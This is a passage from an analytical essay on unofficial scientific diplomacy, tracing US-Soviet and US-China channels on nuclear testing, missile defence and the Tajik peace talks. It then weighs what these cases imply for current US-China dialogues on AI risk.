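Evgeny Velikhov, a younger Soviet physicist, eventually took over both men's jobs after they died, as head of the fusion programme and as a vice president of the Academy, along with some of their American contacts. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) says that he came to arms control through Pugwash and Doty's group. There he and Richard Garwin, an American physicist, discussed cutting each country's arsenal to 2,000 warheads and then to 1,000, at a time when the Soviet Union had about 30,000 and the United States about 20,000. From 1981, committees of the two national academies also met regularly.

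In March 1983, President Reagan announced a programme to defend the United States against missiles, and a group of Soviet academicians published a letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds about such defences. Only the Federation of American Scientists, a private disarmament group, answered directly. Although it had joined a partial boycott of scientific contacts over the Soviet treatment of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, it accepted Velikhov's invitation. Von Hippel, its chairman, met Velikhov that summer and travelled to the Soviet Union in November.

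Velikhov told him that he wanted to reopen the debate of the 1960s with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would explain to Americans why missile defences were a mistake. The Soviet scientists published a book about how to defeat the American system cheaply, and some Soviet citizens demanded their prosecution for giving away secrets. Von Hippel judged the book's direct effect on the American debate negligible, but he thought it helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, not to build a rival system. If so, an argument that Americans had brought to the Soviets in 1964 was still influencing policy in Moscow more than 20 years later, through people who had not been there when the Americans first made it.

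### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The contact with Velikhov had a more concrete use in nuclear testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal because the two governments could not agree on inspections, the same dispute that had nearly ruined Norman Cousins's efforts. American, British and Soviet scientists had agreed at a 1958 conference in Geneva on a system of monitoring stations inside one another's countries, but for nearly three decades no Soviet government wanted to use it.

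Gorbachev changed that in August 1985, when he suspended Soviet nuclear tests and said verification need not be an obstacle to a ban. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen on the physicist Niels Bohr, Velikhov told von Hippel that Moscow might let a foreign group set up seismometers in the Soviet Union. (In 1989, von Hippel dated the conversation to September, but in 2025 he and his colleagues dated it to October.) Velikhov and Gorbachev had known each other for years, so there was some reason to take the offer seriously.

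Early in 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev to propose private monitoring stations. When he learned that the Soviet foreign ministry found the idea unacceptable, he was ready to give up. Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, suggested that Cochran try the Soviet Academy instead. That March, Stone brought him to a meeting in Virginia with scientists representing the Academy, who liked the proposal.

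In April, von Hippel went to Moscow with a group of foreign parliamentarians to see the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The meeting consisted of tea, prepared statements and handshakes. Von Hippel suggested that they visit Velikhov too. Velikhov began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" By the end of the conversation the two men had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

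Cochran presented his plan on 22 May, and the NRDC and the Soviet Academy signed an agreement on 28 May (Cochran 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. American seismologists reached Moscow on 4 July, and on 9 July they and their Soviet colleagues set up the first station at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan. By the end of August, three stations surrounded the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. They were about 200 kilometres from the site according to Cochran, or 100 according to von Hippel.

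*CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), an internal document from the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party, shows who made this possible. It declares the government's support for the scientists' agreement, puts Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side, and orders an interview with him in *Pravda* and television coverage of a station. It is dated 9 July 1986, the day the first station opened. Cochran had understood that Velikhov had approval for the basic idea by 28 May, but the idea met strong opposition when the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, discussed it. The American team was on its way to the Soviet Union, or already there, before the formal decision was written down.

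This document supports the premise that a channel reaches decision-makers better than any other in the four cases. It comes from their own files, names the unofficial agreement and adopts it.

### What the stations measured

Seismometers record ground motion, which analysts can use to tell underground explosions from earthquakes because the two produce compression waves and shear waves in different proportions. Background noise in the ground limits how small a test a station can detect, so the team measured it first. The first instruments were portable, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Later the teams put more sensitive ones in granite, at the bottom of holes 70 to 100 metres deep, to get away from noise at the surface.

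They also recorded earthquakes and industrial explosions up to 2,000 kilometres away to learn how well the local rock carried different waves. This mattered because a country might try to hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the signal. One group of seismologists had calculated that 40 stations sensitive to rapid vibrations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, would be enough to enforce a ban on tests above one kiloton, including tests hidden this way. The group assumed that Soviet sites were quiet and that the rock carried rapid vibrations well, and Cochran reported that the first data from Kazakhstan were consistent with both assumptions.

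The stations could also help settle the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union had broken a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. American estimates came from distant seismometers. But the hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet test looks bigger from far away than an American test of the same size. Seismic magnitude is logarithmic, so a small error in magnitude produces a large error in estimated yield. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, an analyst who ignores a difference of 0.3 between the two sites will estimate a legal 100-kiloton Soviet test at about 250 kilotons, well over the limit.

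An instrument near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, could directly measure how much strength a seismic wave loses on the way from Nevada. The loss is the same in both directions, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests, so recordings of Nevada explosions would show how to correct the estimates of Soviet yields. Cochran's preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance.

After Gorbachev ended his moratorium in February 1987, the stations could not record Soviet tests, because a military official flew in a few days before each one, shut down the instruments and sealed them. Getting the staff back afterwards took so long that the stations were out of action about half the time that spring. Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm to the main purpose, which was to show that such instruments could confirm that no secret tests were taking place. One odd benefit was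 that the shutdowns gave a private American environmental group advance notice of the tests, which Moscow had never announced before.

Access mattered politically because it contradicted a belief that had shaped negotiations since the 1950s, that the Soviet Union would never let foreigners monitor its test sites up close. On 8 August 1986, Representative Edward Markey showed the first recording from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House of Representatives. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet moratorium continued. The Los Angeles Times editorial *It's Encouraging*, from that July, pointed out that Moscow had approved the project shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. Von Hippel thought the stations probably had more political effect than the moratorium. He and his colleagues also link them to Congress's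 1992 decision to end American testing and to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. But they all took part in the work or in Velikhov's wider projects, and much else happened in those ten years, including the end of the Soviet Union.

The American government was less welcoming than the Soviet one. The unofficial channel had reached the Soviet leadership, but in Washington it had reached only Congress. The administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations around the Nevada test site unless they first watched a nuclear explosion there and a demonstration of the administration's preferred way of measuring it. If they did not, they could stay for only seven days. The two teams ended up meeting in California, where they chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

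The first seismic monitoring station came three years after von Hippel first met Velikhov. Because of that contact, the Americans already knew a Soviet scientist who could get an answer from Gorbachev, and they knew to ask him instead of the foreign ministry. The technical idea was 28 years old and would have survived without the contact.

### From the Dartmouth Conference to Tajikistan

The Dartmouth Conference, whose members were meeting during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, set up a working group on regional conflicts that began meeting in 1982. Relations between Washington and Moscow were then about as bad as they had been for years. The group's first chairmen were Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat who had worked on the Camp David agreement between Egypt and Israel, and Yevgeny Primakov, who directed the Soviet Institute of Oriental Studies. The group discussed places where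 the superpowers backed opposite sides, such as Afghanistan and the Middle East, and aimed to stop those wars from drawing in the United States and the Soviet Union.

That purpose disappeared with the Soviet Union in December 1991. The group's American and Russian members had spent nearly a decade learning how to talk about wars in other countries, and in 1992 they looked for a conflict where they could try their method with the warring sides. They chose Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia, where civil war had broken out that spring between the government and a mix of Islamic, democratic and regional opponents. The Russian members knew the country and could find Tajiks from the various factions who were willing to come.

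The Inter-Tajik Dialogue first met in Moscow in March 1993, with Americans and Russians as joint moderators. Saunders called the method sustained dialogue and described five stages, in which people decide to take part, list the problems between them, examine what drives those problems, work out steps that could change the relationship, and find ways to carry out those steps. The method depends on the same people returning, because someone who missed the arguments about who did what to whom can't easily help draft a plan.

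The moderators recalled that participants could barely look at one another at first. Within about a year, the opposition members had presented a common platform, and members close to the government had questioned them about it and reported back home that there was something to negotiate. The two sides began United Nations talks in April 1994 and signed a peace agreement in Moscow in June 1997. Some dialogue members also sat on the official delegations, and some later joined the commission that supervised the peace.

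Most of what outsiders know about the dialogue's influence comes from Saunders and his colleagues. The dates fit their account, but Russia, Iran and the UN were also pressing for talks, and a government struggling to win the war had its own reasons to negotiate. There is stronger evidence that the group was reused. It had formed to prevent conflict between two superpowers, and 11 years later it became a team of mediators in a country that had not been independent when the group began. Primakov had become Russia's foreign minister by the time the parties signed in Moscow.

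This only partly supports the insurance argument. It suggests that a working group can be useful in ways nobody could have predicted, so a funder who counts only foreseeable uses will undervalue it. But the same reasoning could defend almost any group of experienced people who get along. The skill that carried over was running a dialogue, which the group's members could have learned in many other places.

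### Weapons scientists who worked for the state

American and Soviet scientists who designed nuclear weapons had much less contact with each other than those who campaigned to limit them. The designers could not speak freely at Pugwash meetings, and both governments guarded their laboratories. Their first serious cooperation came in 1988, when the two governments ordered it. It was official rather than Track II, so it can serve only as a comparison.

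It grew out of the dispute that had kept the Soviet seismologists away from Nevada. The Reagan administration wanted to check compliance with the 150-kiloton limit using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes it. The speed of the crushing shows how big the explosion was. Soviet experts objected that the method works only if the host tells the truth about the local rock and the position of the bomb. Cochran explained that if those are uncertain, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the method is least reliable when the host is cheating.

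The two governments eventually agreed to try it on each other's territory, alongside seismic methods. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. As planned, both countries used the results in new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, which they ratified in 1990.

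The contacts made during the test-site work found an unplanned use after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia inherited hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which the Soviet state had protected mainly with fences, guards and fear of punishment. Russia had poor records of how much material each building held, and the guards and scientists sometimes went unpaid. In February 1992, Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, visited Sarov, the closed city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. His hosts included people Americans had come to know through the test-site work. Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team in Nevada in 1988, became Russia's minister of atomic energy that year.

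American and Russian laboratories began with joint physics experiments. From 1994, they worked together to install detectors, locks and accounting systems at Russian nuclear sites. One of the first was the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which Velikhov directed. Von Hippel, then working in the White House, helped start the government's programme. The two sets of contacts met in this work. State scientists supplied the equipment and technical staff, and Velikhov and von Hippel, both veterans of the unofficial projects, held posts where they could speed it up.

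People in both camps claim some credit for what followed. The introduction to a January 2026 interview in Columbia University's *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026) describes Cochran's early cooperation with the Soviet Union as an important basis for the agreement that turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel. Mikhailov, the minister responsible, played a more direct part in that deal than any private scientist.

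Unlike unofficial groups, the weapons scientists already had security clearances, budgets and custody of the material when the opening came in 1992. They needed permission from their governments but not an introduction to them. However, their contact with each other could not start until both governments wanted it, in 1988, when private scientists had already been talking for 31 years.

### Four lags

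Each lag below runs from the first contact that mattered to the first use by someone who could decide or mediate. The starting points are debatable. If the seismic case began with the Geneva plan of 1958 rather than von Hippel's meeting with Velikhov, its lag would be 28 years instead of three. The missile defence lag would drop to under six years if it ended with the start of official talks.

None of these groups was inactive for the whole interval. They met, argued and published for their own reasons, and the clearest pause was in Doty's group before December 1967. The cases therefore provide little evidence about the minimum upkeep a channel needs. They also provide little evidence about vocabulary, since none of them depended on a shared term. The "minimum umbrella" never appeared in the ABM Treaty, and the American and Chinese nuclear glossary remains the best example of reusable vocabulary.

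| Case | First contact | What opened the door | First use | Lag | What was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Udaipur and Cambridge, 1964 | Both governments' wish for an arms agreement | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 8 years | An idea: defences spur the other side to build more missiles |
| Test-ban monitoring | Von Hippel and Velikhov, 1983 | Gorbachev's rise and his halt to testing | First station in Kazakhstan, 1986 | 3 years | A person: Velikhov, who could reach Gorbachev |
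| Tajik civil war | Dartmouth working group, 1982 | The end of the Soviet Union and the outbreak of war | Inter-Tajik Dialogue, 1993 | 11 years | A procedure: repeated meetings of the same people under joint moderators |
| Nuclear material (state scientists, for comparison) | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | The end of the Soviet Union | Laboratory visits in 1992, security work from 1994 | 4 to 6 years | People, and the habit of working at each other's sites |

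## How far the nuclear record supports the argument

People remember the unofficial channels behind the missile defence treaty, the seismometers in Kazakhstan and the Tajik peace talks because those channels succeeded. A historian can follow a conversation in 1964 to a treaty in 1972, but hardly anyone writes about two professors who met for ten years without changing anything. The well-known cases therefore can't show on their own that unofficial channels generally work if people are patient.

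### The forgotten channels

Nobody seems to have counted the unofficial channels between Americans and Soviets. Seven are easy to name: the Pugwash Conferences, the Dartmouth Conference, Paul Doty's study group, the committees of the two national academies, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and the separate projects that the Federation of American Scientists and the NRDC ran with Evgeny Velikhov. Five of the seven had some part in the three unofficial successes.

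If there was one forgotten group for every famous one, and none of the forgotten groups achieved anything, the rate falls to 36%. With ten forgotten groups for every famous one, it falls to 6%. The successes are the same in all three calculations, so studying them more closely can't show which rate is right.

Applying the break-even rule requires a still harder estimate, the share of occasions on which a channel survives and gets its message through. Even the famous groups sometimes failed, as Pugwash contacts did over Vietnam in the same year that Doty's group met in Moscow.

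A fairer sample would start from a list of dialogues drawn up without regard to success. Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, comes close to providing one in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He names eight American organisations that held Track 1.5 talks with Chinese agencies, in addition to long-running series at Stanford and the National Academies. He also cites a 2020 review of several such dialogues by Brad Roberts, who found that they improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and terminology but produced no sustained change in policy.

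That record is much less flattering, but it doesn't prove that the dialogues weren't worth holding. If each of ten dialogues had a 10% chance of success, all ten would fail about 35% of the time. Defenders can also point out that Beijing has shown little interest in nuclear arms talks, so these dialogues never had a chance to be useful, and insurance isn't worthless just because it goes unused. They might also say that some successes stay secret, since governments like being able to deny that they took advice from private citizens. That is probably true of a few, but nobody knows how many.

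Hecker's own experience shows another kind of failure, in which an expert has good access but little influence. He visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010, compared notes with Chinese weapons scientists after each trip, and briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Biden's, yet he says his assessments had little effect on policy. A funder who measured only access would have judged his work a complete success.

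### Scientists or leaders?

The best-known argument that the scientists had influence is Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Russian archives and interviews to study Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. Evangelista concluded that foreign scientists and activists were at times crucial, because they gave a closed society information and ideas and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones.

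Critics think the activists hardly mattered and that the Reagan administration deserves the credit for ending the Cold War. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, lists other possible reasons why the world escaped a nuclear war, including Soviet fear, wise leaders, deterrence and luck. Evidence can't easily settle a question that large, but for a single decision, researchers can find out who briefed whom and whether the leader had already made up his mind.

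Test monitoring gives unusually clear evidence because the scientists made contact before the Soviet leadership changed. Frank von Hippel and Velikhov met in 1983, but no monitoring station followed until Gorbachev took power. Gorbachev also suspended Soviet tests before Velikhov raised the idea of foreign seismometers, so his wish for a test ban did not come from the scientists. Both facts support crediting Gorbachev. But in 1986, under Gorbachev, the Soviet foreign ministry rejected the monitoring plan and the Academy accepted it. Going through the Academy therefore made a difference too, and the stations probably needed both Gorbachev and the contact between scientists.

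The papers that would settle whether scientists changed the Soviet position on the missile defence treaty are missing. A memo that put the scientists' argument to Alexei Kosygin or Leonid Brezhnev before the position changed would support Evangelista, especially if the leader then used it against generals who wanted a bigger system. Evidence that Soviet leaders had already turned against missile defence because of its cost would suggest that the scientists echoed the change more than they caused it. Official negotiators could also have worked out the bargain themselves during more than two years of talks.

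The insurance argument can hold even if the scientists' channel contributed only modestly to arms control, because a channel can be worth its cost without being the main cause of a treaty. But the benefit claimed for it should then be modest too. Suppose a treaty saves $10 billion a year and the scientists' work brought it forward by one month. The channel's benefit is then about $830 million, and crediting it with the whole treaty would greatly exaggerate its value.

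Evangelista's explanation also fits AI less well because it depends on Soviet isolation. In 1964, a Soviet official had few ways to find out how American strategists thought. A Chinese official today can read American AI safety research online within hours of its publication. Dialogues are no longer needed to share ideas, but they can still convey things that people don't publish, such as which proposals a ministry would refuse to discuss.

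### Scientists who needed permission

The Soviet state chose which scientists could meet Americans and could refuse permission, as it did to Mikhail Millionshchikov in 1966. When a Soviet participant agreed with an American proposal, he might have found it convincing, or he might have had instructions to agree. His agreement is therefore poor evidence that independent experts on both sides had reached the same conclusion.

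A friendly host can also leave out the most important thing. In October 1994, Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, at its main site in Mianyang. He found its scientists candid, even about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, the academy exploded a nuclear device at its Lop Nur test site.

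But a scientist whom the state trusts can arrange access that an independent scientist cannot. The physicist Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai had met Ray Nix, who later became a physicist at Los Alamos, when both were young researchers in Copenhagen. Yang used his American contacts to invite Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, who in 1982 became the first Westerner to see Lop Nur. It seemed remarkable that a university professor could arrange this. Yang's close work with the founders of China's bomb programme became widely known only after he died in 2022.

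Yang also understood the value of unofficial status. In 1994, he told Hecker that he could deal directly with the weapons academy if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military's science commission if he came as an official. "No mixing," he added. The state controlled both routes but allowed more through the unofficial one.

State control even makes some signals easier to interpret, because attendance that requires government permission reveals something about policy, while an independent professor's attendance does not. When Moscow finally let Doty's group meet in 1967, the Americans learned more about Soviet policy from that decision than from most of what was said at the meeting.

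The same probably applies to Chinese participants in AI dialogues. Guest and colleagues point to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an AI developer with funding from the central and city governments, which arguably has no American equivalent. Someone from such a body may be well placed to take a warning to a minister. But supervised contacts are better suited to diplomatic openings than to emergencies. Under the break-even rule, supervision makes a working channel more likely to reach decision-makers but less likely to survive a crisis, because the supervising government can shut it down.

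### How the US-China laboratory exchange ended

In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ran an exchange that shows how quickly a channel can close. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes it as unofficial because no government officials took part in the exchanges. But the scientists worked for state laboratories and both governments oversaw them closely, so it was closer to official (Track I) diplomacy than to Pugwash.

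The State Department requested the programme in July 1994, after years of informal visits. Even at its peak, it used only the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories, plus a fraction of one official's time, according to Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) in *The Cox Committee Report*. Each country paid its own costs.

The American side took elaborate precautions against spying. An interagency group approved the subjects, which included protecting nuclear material and monitoring a test ban. Counterintelligence staff checked the Chinese visitors, briefed American scientists before they travelled, and questioned them when they returned. Hecker thought the bureaucracy was stifling. Los Alamos had already lost its close ties to the Chinese weapons designers before any scandal, because the bureaucracy limited the subjects.

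The work was nevertheless beginning to produce results. In July 1998, the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and counting nuclear material at a civilian institute near Beijing. China's test-site institute had turned down a joint seismic project in 1996 because it worried about revealing the size of past Chinese tests. By late 1998, the programme's list of next steps included joint work with the institute on seismic monitoring, a practice inspection, and a trial of the new safeguards at a Chinese fuel plant.

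In June 1998, the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American companies had helped China improve its missiles when they used Chinese rockets to launch their satellites. That October, the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee's public report in May 1999 accused China of stealing classified information on the W-88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

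China began withdrawing from the exchange before the public report appeared. Some of the findings came out in January, and in February the test-site institute told the Americans that the seismic work would have to wait for "more propitious times". The civilian institute postponed a visit by American officials. Then Sha Zukang, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, cancelled his part in a meeting at an American laboratory, saying that his presence would only inflame passions. Other cancellations followed, and the exchange stopped.

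China probably did obtain classified warhead information by espionage. An independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that it had, and that this had probably speeded up its weapons work. But the panel also recommended weighing the benefits of scientific contacts instead of simply abandoning them. Marco Di Capua, who handled Chinese affairs at the Livermore laboratory and wrote the chapter on the exchange for Johnston and colleagues, insists that its discussions never came close to anything useful for Chinese weapons. He had an interest in saying so, but there is no good evidence that secrets leaked through the exchange.

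The Americans had learned secrets from their visits too. Three of the five people who toured Lop Nur in 1990 had ties to intelligence work. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what American visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese explosions. A channel can benefit one country in a way that gives the other good reason to close it.

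### A letter that nobody would sign

Both sides later wanted to restart the exchange, so the case is a good test of whether a closed channel can reopen. In January 2004, Hecker met Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, in Beijing. They knew each other from the 1990s and agreed on what the laboratories could do together. But Hu said General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, required a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

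Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get approval for such a letter. His colleagues in the Bush administration would accept the word "legal" but, after the Cox Report, not "beneficial". The wording mattered to Qian because the accusations had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose friends and relatives seemed to believe they had merely copied American designs. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchange, but nobody ever signed the letter.

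In the ship model, this channel had hardly rusted. The people were alive, interested and still in contact after five years, and restarting would have cost little money. The obstacle was one word that neither government could concede. A defender who counts surviving friendships would have rated the channel healthy, although it was useless for its original purpose.

When the exchange ended, the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's nuclear weapons complex. American scientists had helped civilian institutes protect their nuclear material, but they could no longer tell how many of those protections the military sites had adopted. Early conversations about making warheads safer and verifying a test ban also ended. Hecker believes these conversations could have laid the foundation for official arms talks. He may be right, but China has since expanded its arsenal for its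 own reasons, and nothing suggests that a few dozen scientists could have stopped it.

Less official contacts lasted better. The Stanford political scientist John Lewis kept meeting the weapons academy's experts after 1999, and Hecker reached Hu through Lewis's contacts. After Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, he worked with the academy's experts again, in workshops that continued until 2022. Civilian cooperation also recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material.

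This is fairly good evidence for unofficial channels, since the ones that depended least on government approval survived the scandal. But the Stanford group could not put equipment into a Chinese laboratory or measure a nuclear test. Its contacts lasted partly because they were more limited and governments had less reason to fear them.

### US-Russian contacts after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested many more channels at once. Within two days, the United States suspended its official strategic stability talks with Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain* (2022). That June, the White House told government bodies to wind down research with Russian state institutes and limit contact with their leaders, in its *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* (2022).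 Velikhov led such an institute when he helped American scientists secure Russian nuclear material in the 1990s. An American government laboratory would have had to limit contact with someone in his position, but a private scientist could still have called him.

More than 1,000 scientists from Russian institutions took part in experiments at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN announced that it would not renew its agreement with Russia when it expired in 2024, the American Institute of Physics reported. Retired American and Russian officers had held four online discussions in 2020 and 2021 about avoiding a military clash. The Stimson Center's *U.S.-Russia Military to Military Dialogue* notes that most of the tension-reducing activities cited in the officers' report stopped after the war began. Even the two countries' long cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons was breaking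 down, according to Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues (2024).

Some experts kept talking after official talks stopped. In June 2023, Pugwash held an online meeting with 15 experts and former officials from the United States, Russia and Europe to look for steps that might restart the official talks (Pugwash 2023). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Promoting Dialogue on Arms Control and Disarmament* describes a series of Track II meetings that also includes Chinese experts.

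It's less clear that anyone in the Russian government was paying attention. In *Russia Believes Track II Contacts With US on Ukraine Not Needed Now* (2024), the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the ministry received information about unofficial talks with the US on Ukraine but did not find them useful, because the Western participants were biased. She also said that the ministry had no right to forbid them. But the PIR Center, a Russian institute, says in *Rebuilding the Russian-American Dialogue on Global Security* that it bases its unofficial diplomacy on the foreign ministry's positions and priorities, which suggests that Russian experts are less free than Zakharova implied.

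These channels survived, and the Russian government received information about some of them, but it is unclear whether it used what it learned. The United States and Russia agreed to resume high-level military contacts in February 2026, while senior officials from both countries were in Abu Dhabi for talks on ending the war, according to CBS News' *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication*. In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals. In December, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed to a wider opening for talks. It is too early to know whether experts who met through the war years shaped those talks, but if they did, the talks would be a strong new case for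 the insurance argument.

### What changes when the danger is AI

Even a reliable success rate for nuclear dialogues would not apply directly to AI. Four differences affect the value of a standing channel, some raising it and others lowering it.

| Difference | Nuclear weapons | AI | Value of a standing channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| State control | Governments own the weapons and run the laboratories | Control is looser, especially in the United States | Lower |
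| Private firms | Mostly contractors | They build the systems and hold the records | Higher, if their staff take part |
| Speed of change | Arguments stay useful for decades | Technical knowledge ages within a few years | Lower for a dormant channel |
| Visibility | Tests shake the ground and missile silos show up from space | Dangerous work can look like ordinary computing | Higher in an emergency, lower in an opening |

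State control made the nuclear scientists' task simpler. Once Gorbachev approved the seismic stations, Soviet officials had to let them in. An American president who accepted a scientist's argument about AI might still need a new law or the agreement of several companies to act on it. Central control also makes official hotlines more useful. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 (War on the Rocks, 2026). The people at each end commanded the weapons that worried the other side, whereas no official on an AI hotline would control every dangerous system in their country.

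For the same reason, people who work at AI companies may know why a system misbehaved before their government does, an advantage few private citizens had in 1962. An unofficial channel that includes them can provide information that an official line lacks, so private ownership makes such a channel more valuable, though not one made up of retired diplomats. Contacts with company staff are more useful but less durable, because staff change jobs often and have trade secrets to protect.

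Rapid change hurts a dormant channel most. The plan for seismic stations went unused for 28 years and still worked, because the way rock carries waves hadn't changed. Suppose a technical idea loses half its usefulness every ten years. After eight years, the time between the first missile defence talks and the treaty, it would keep 57% of its value. If it loses half every two years, which seems at least as plausible for AI, it would keep only 6%. Trust between people doesn't fade that fast, so this is a reason to keep a group meeting and learning, and to doubt that an old list of contacts will be much use. An AI channel also needs more upkeep than a nuclear one, which raises the insurance premium.

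The hardest difference to judge between nuclear weapons and AI is how easily each can be monitored. War on the Rocks argues that AI is poorly suited to arms control because cheating is hard to detect and countries don't want to disclose what their systems can do. Cochran's seismometers gave both governments measurements they didn't have to take on trust, and nobody has an equally simple instrument for AI. A political opening is therefore less likely to lead to a treaty that experts can help verify, which makes keeping those experts in touch less valuable.

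In an emergency, governments need more explanation when they can observe less. War on the Rocks mentions a false intelligence report, written by AI, that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. Satellites could not have exposed that mistake, though someone who knew how AI systems invent facts might have. But governments can find such people at home. A foreign contact helps only if the other country has the missing facts and the contact has seen them and is free to discuss them.

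## What the official AI openings of 2023 to 2026 show

Between 2023 and 2026, the American and Chinese governments repeatedly agreed to discuss subjects they had been avoiding, most of them about AI. Unofficial AI dialogues were already running at the time, so these openings can be used to test the insurance argument for AI itself, mainly its premise that a channel reaches decision-makers and improves what they do. Most of the evidence is testimony, and several of the people giving it run or attend the dialogues they praise.

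### The restored military talks of 2023

The best testimony that officials used Track II comes from Sarah Beran, who was one of them. She told KPBS that the Biden administration tried out ideas for restoring military talks in unofficial dialogues before negotiating formally. Unlike an organiser, who can only hope that someone in government is listening, Beran knew what her own side did with the answers. However, as the incoming head of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, she also has a reason to remember the dialogues as useful.

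In her account, the ideas came from the government, and the dialogues gave officials somewhere to try them out. If an American diplomat formally proposes a meeting of defence ministers and Beijing refuses, China may find it awkward to accept a similar proposal a month later. If a retired official raises the idea at an unofficial meeting instead, a Chinese participant can reply that ministers are too senior but staff officers might be possible, and neither government has refused anything.

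This works only if the Chinese participants know what their government would accept, or can find out. Beran's account suggests they did. But the two countries still had embassies, so diplomats could have carried the same ideas, and she doesn't say how much longer that would have taken. The dialogues probably made the negotiation easier, but it is much less clear that they made it possible.

### A bad start in Geneva

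Biden and Xi also agreed at their 2023 summit that their governments would talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. By then, Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI and national security for more than four years. If an active unofficial dialogue were enough to give official talks a good start, the Geneva talks should have started well.

Ryan Hass, who takes part in that dialogue, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in a conversation that Brookings published. He said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

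Tech Policy Press describes the Geneva meeting as focused on military uses of AI and credits the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare it. That is hard to reconcile with Carnegie's account. If Carnegie is right, the experts in the dialogue had prepared for a different conversation, about the laws of war and human control of weapons. Their glossary also came out three months after the meeting, too late for the delegations to use.

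The difference in subject is only a partial excuse. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told KPBS that unofficial dialogues provide "a sort of road map" of each side's views and likely reactions. People who had spent years with Chinese experts should have been able to warn Washington that Beijing would raise export controls. Perhaps somebody did and officials ignored the warning, or perhaps nobody asked. In terms of the break-even rule, the channel had survived, but it either failed to reach the people planning the meeting or didn't help them.

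Hass has mixed interests here. As a participant in unofficial talks, he might like to blame the diplomats, but a bad meeting after years of groundwork also reflects poorly on the groundwork. Neither he nor R. David Edelman, who said only that it "didn't go great, as I understand", claims to have attended. Carnegie's account describes the same mismatch, which makes their judgement more credible.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

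Biden and Xi reached their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons six months after Geneva. Jack Shanahan's claim that Track II made it possible is much stronger than Beran's, because it implies there would have been no agreement without the dialogues.

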